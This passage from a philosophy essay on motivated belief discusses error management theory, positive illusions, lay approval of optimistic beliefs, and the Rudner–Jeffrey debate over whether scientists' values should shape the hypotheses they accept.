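Evolution could have given people false beliefs because they are useful. Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) develops *error management theory*, which predicts that when one kind of error has consistently done more harm than another, natural selection will favour a bias towards the less harmful one. For example, an animal that moves away from a stick because it looks like a snake wastes a little energy, but ignoring a real snake may kill it. One of the paper's calculations assumes that there are nine sticks for every snake and that ignoring a snake is 50 times as harmful as moving away needlessly. The animal then does best to move away even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the evidence it has.

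An animal can move away without falsely believing that there is a snake. With nine sticks for every snake, and evidence that favours a stick to that degree, the probability of a snake is about 2%. An animal that had exactly this credence and compared the costs would also move away. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so by their definition this animal has adopted the belief that there is a snake.

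McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this definition confuses a bias in behaviour with a bias in belief. Let z be the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the lesser one. If an agent always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, it will guard against the worse error whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+z}$$

For the man at the woodpile, fleeing from a stick loses 1 unit, and staying near a snake is 99 units worse than fleeing from it. So z is 99 and the threshold is 0.01, as before. Even small differences in harm have a large effect, since the threshold falls from 0.5 when the errors are equally bad to 0.25 when missing a threat is three times as bad as a false alarm. People can therefore act cautiously without believing anything false. They often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, but this needn't mean that their bodies have misjudged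 the danger, because a needless cough does much less harm than a disease.

As with the walker's umbrella, an observer can infer little about belief from cautious behaviour. To measure belief, an experimenter has to make both errors equally bad for the participant, and even that may not be enough. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people guessed whether they would find something, such as fruit, on their next attempt. They earned the same for every correct guess and tended to guess streaks, although the results were as random as fair coin tosses. But when the results are random, every way of guessing does equally well, so people could have guessed streaks without believing in them. McKay and Efferson suggest tossing two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. If each lands on its favoured side 80% of the time, someone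 who always predicts a repeat of the last toss will be right only 32% of the time.

A 1982 study by Antonia Abbey provides better evidence of biased belief. Hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs, and male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. Both groups saw the same conversations, so they can't both have been accurate. But McKay and Efferson point out that the male and female observers may have started with different expectations that their past experience justified.

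### When an agent can't correct for the stakes

McKay and Efferson argue that false beliefs can be an advantage, but only if something prevents accurate ones. For example, people tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it does. An accurate estimate would be better, since a person could still choose to get ready early. But if the brain's estimates are bound to be wrong, they are better too early than too late. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate inference might need too much neural circuitry, and leave it to others to find out whether it does.

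Another possible constraint is a planner that can't adjust. Suppose the man at the woodpile has a reflex that makes him step away only when his credence exceeds 0.5. With an accurate credence of 0.02, he stays and loses 2 on average. If he inflates his credence, he steps away and loses 1. Inflation therefore gains him 1 at every rustle, but it loses him 8 whenever he considers hiring the snake catcher, so it is worthwhile only if he hears more than eight rustles for each hiring decision. An insect that uses the information only to run away has no other plans that the error could spoil. Useful error is therefore more plausible in simple animals than in people, who use the same belief for many purposes.

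People sometimes create this situation deliberately. A woman who is always late might set her kitchen clock ten minutes fast. This helps only while she forgets to subtract the ten minutes, and it may make a guest leave too early for a train.

Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that humans evolved a general ability to bias their own beliefs and doubts, guided by experience and what their culture teaches them about serious errors. But someone who knows which error is worse can use that knowledge to act more cautiously, so the theory would have to explain why this knowledge can influence belief but not action.

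Institutions have less need for useful errors because they can write down how bad each possible error would be. Johnson et al. (2013) list cancer treatment and nuclear plant design among the problems where people have to balance possible errors. Engineers can build a plant to withstand an earthquake even if they think it has only a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year.

### Positive illusions

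The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people tend to have *positive illusions*, such as overrating themselves and being too optimistic about the future. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured because the beliefs themselves are useful. They excluded cautious rules of action, such as fleeing at a 2% chance of danger, and false beliefs that are only by-products of a useful system. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions met their conditions.

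Wilson and Lynn (2010) replied that the case for positive illusions is weak, although they think people depend heavily on other useful false beliefs. The evidence on whether positive illusions help people is mixed. A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves tend to be better adjusted, including in studies that followed them over time. They made a good impression on strangers, but this advantage faded as people got to know them. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer reported in 2001 that students who overestimated their academic ability did not get better grades and were no more likely to graduate. Over four years, their self-esteem fell and they lost interest in their studies.

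These findings are compatible if positive illusions make people feel better without making them more successful. But illusion is hard to distinguish from justified confidence. A student who expects to finish in the top tenth may know she has abilities that an entrance exam didn't measure, and those abilities may be why she is happy. Experimenters can't easily assign illusions to people at random and follow those people for years. So there is some evidence that mild overconfidence is pleasant, but little reason to recommend it as a way to do better.

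### What ordinary people approve of

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review evidence that people sometimes openly approve of biased beliefs. In one study, participants thought that a person deciding whether to open a small business should judge its prospects accurately, but that overconfidence was better once the person had opened it. Many psychologists have assumed instead that people want their beliefs to be accurate and don't notice when their wishes get in the way.

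In another study, participants read about a newlywed whose evidence, they agreed, pointed to a high chance of divorce. Some read that he put the chance at 70%, and others that he put it at zero. Those who read the zero estimate rated his belief as morally better and more justified, and agreed more strongly that he had enough evidence for it. In a third case, participants thought that someone with a seriously ill spouse should be more hopeful than the doctor's prognosis warranted, especially if they thought hope would help the spouse.

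The business study fits the confinement argument better than it may seem. Before the owner decides, several plans depend on the estimate. Afterwards, confidence mainly helps the owner carry out one plan. But a new owner still needs an accurate estimate to decide whether to borrow more money and when to give up.

The newlywed may be using a number to express a commitment. When he tells his wife on their wedding day that there is no chance they will divorce, he is making a promise, and a forecast of 70% would sound like a refusal to make it. This wouldn't explain why participants thought he had better evidence for the promise. Perhaps the evidence looked stronger to them because they approved of the belief, in which case their own judgment was motivated. Either way, the findings show that many people sometimes reject the confinement claim, but not that they are right to do so. According to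 Cusimano and Lombrozo, people who care more about following the evidence also tend to hold more accurate beliefs.

### Whether scientists can leave the stakes to others

Scientists are supposed to keep their wishes out of their conclusions more strictly than newlyweds are. Cusimano and Lombrozo report that philosophers broadly agree that values should influence which questions scientists study, which experiments are too harmful to run and how much evidence a risky decision needs. For example, values can affect how much testing a vaccine needs before it is distributed, but many scholars think they should not influence whether scientists *believe* the vaccine is safe.

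The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep their values from influencing which hypotheses they accept. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

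The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory finds a 0.5% chance that a batch of vaccine contains live virus. A vet with a dying herd might use it, while a school doctor might throw it away. If the laboratory had to declare the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict would be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey's reply applies the confinement argument to a whole community, where many people plan from the same estimate and each decides how cautious to be.

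Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. A walker can be 40% confident of rain without first deciding whether there is enough evidence that 40% is the right number.

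That may stop the regress in theory, but in practice scientists have to settle many smaller questions before they can calculate a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas used the example of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose 20 of 100 slides clearly show a tumour, 70 clearly don't, and 10 are ambiguous. A pathologist worried about public health might count all 10 and report 30 tumours, while one worried about needless regulation might report 20.

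On Jeffrey's view, a pathologist could count each doubtful slide as half a tumour and report 25. But she would still have to decide which slides are doubtful and when to stop examining them. Rudner's defenders are right that she needs some view of how much precision is worth to do this. It doesn't follow that she should call a doubtful slide a tumour because she would like to see dioxin banned.

Another reason to keep caution out of the count is practical. If the pathologist doubles the risk to be safe, the statistician doubles it again, and the regulator applies a tenfold safety margin, the final limit will be forty times as strict as the evidence suggests. But the regulator will think it is only ten times as strict. Publishing the number of doubtful slides lets the regulator see where the caution came in, even if the pathologist couldn't avoid every judgment about the stakes.

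### A verdict for each entry point

Everyone in these disputes allows desires to influence *action*, and the formula for fleeing from snakes shows how strong that influence can reasonably be. Clifford could still warn that acting as though something were true makes it easier to believe. Pascal relied on this when he advised unbelievers to go to mass.

Desires also have a proper role in inquiry, since people have to choose which questions deserve their time. James thought that a person with no interest in the results makes a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator is eager for a particular answer but equally nervous about being deceived. Desires become a problem when people check only the conclusions they dislike. Kelly points out that a perfectly rational person could do this and collect pleasant beliefs without ever going beyond the evidence. But that person would have to allow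 for the one-sidedness of their search, and the house buyer who stops at the third house probably doesn't. Since free evidence normally can't make a decision worse on average, anyone who avoids it needs a special reason. A patient who doesn't want to hear her prognosis can fairly say that it wouldn't change any of her plans, though Clifford says that it is never lawful to stifle a doubt.

The confinement claim can't be literally true of *representation*, because nobody can model everything and only goals can determine what is worth including. Under it, we can still fault the shipowner for putting the builders out of his mind, because he did so to avoid unpleasant thoughts even though the builders mattered to his decision. Rudner's defenders could say that there is no neutral set of categories to compare his with. That is a good point about doubtful slides, but it doesn't excuse the shipowner,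 who knew exactly what he was trying not to think about.

The confinement claim is a good rule for *credence*, though it has exceptions. It can fail when confidence changes the outcome, when the planner can't adjust its caution, or when a belief brings enough comfort to outweigh the bad decisions it causes, as it can in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Clifford's followers could reply that people who want an exception are the worst judges of whether they deserve one, as the shipowner would certainly have claimed one. Rinard could reply that a rule without exceptions makes some people give up happiness or even their health for accuracy that is no use to them. How much harm a false hope does depends on what the person still has to decide. A patient with a 10% chance of recovery who has finished her treatment and put her affairs in order may lose very little by being too hopeful. If she still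 has to choose between a painful operation and going home, she needs to know that her chance is 10%.
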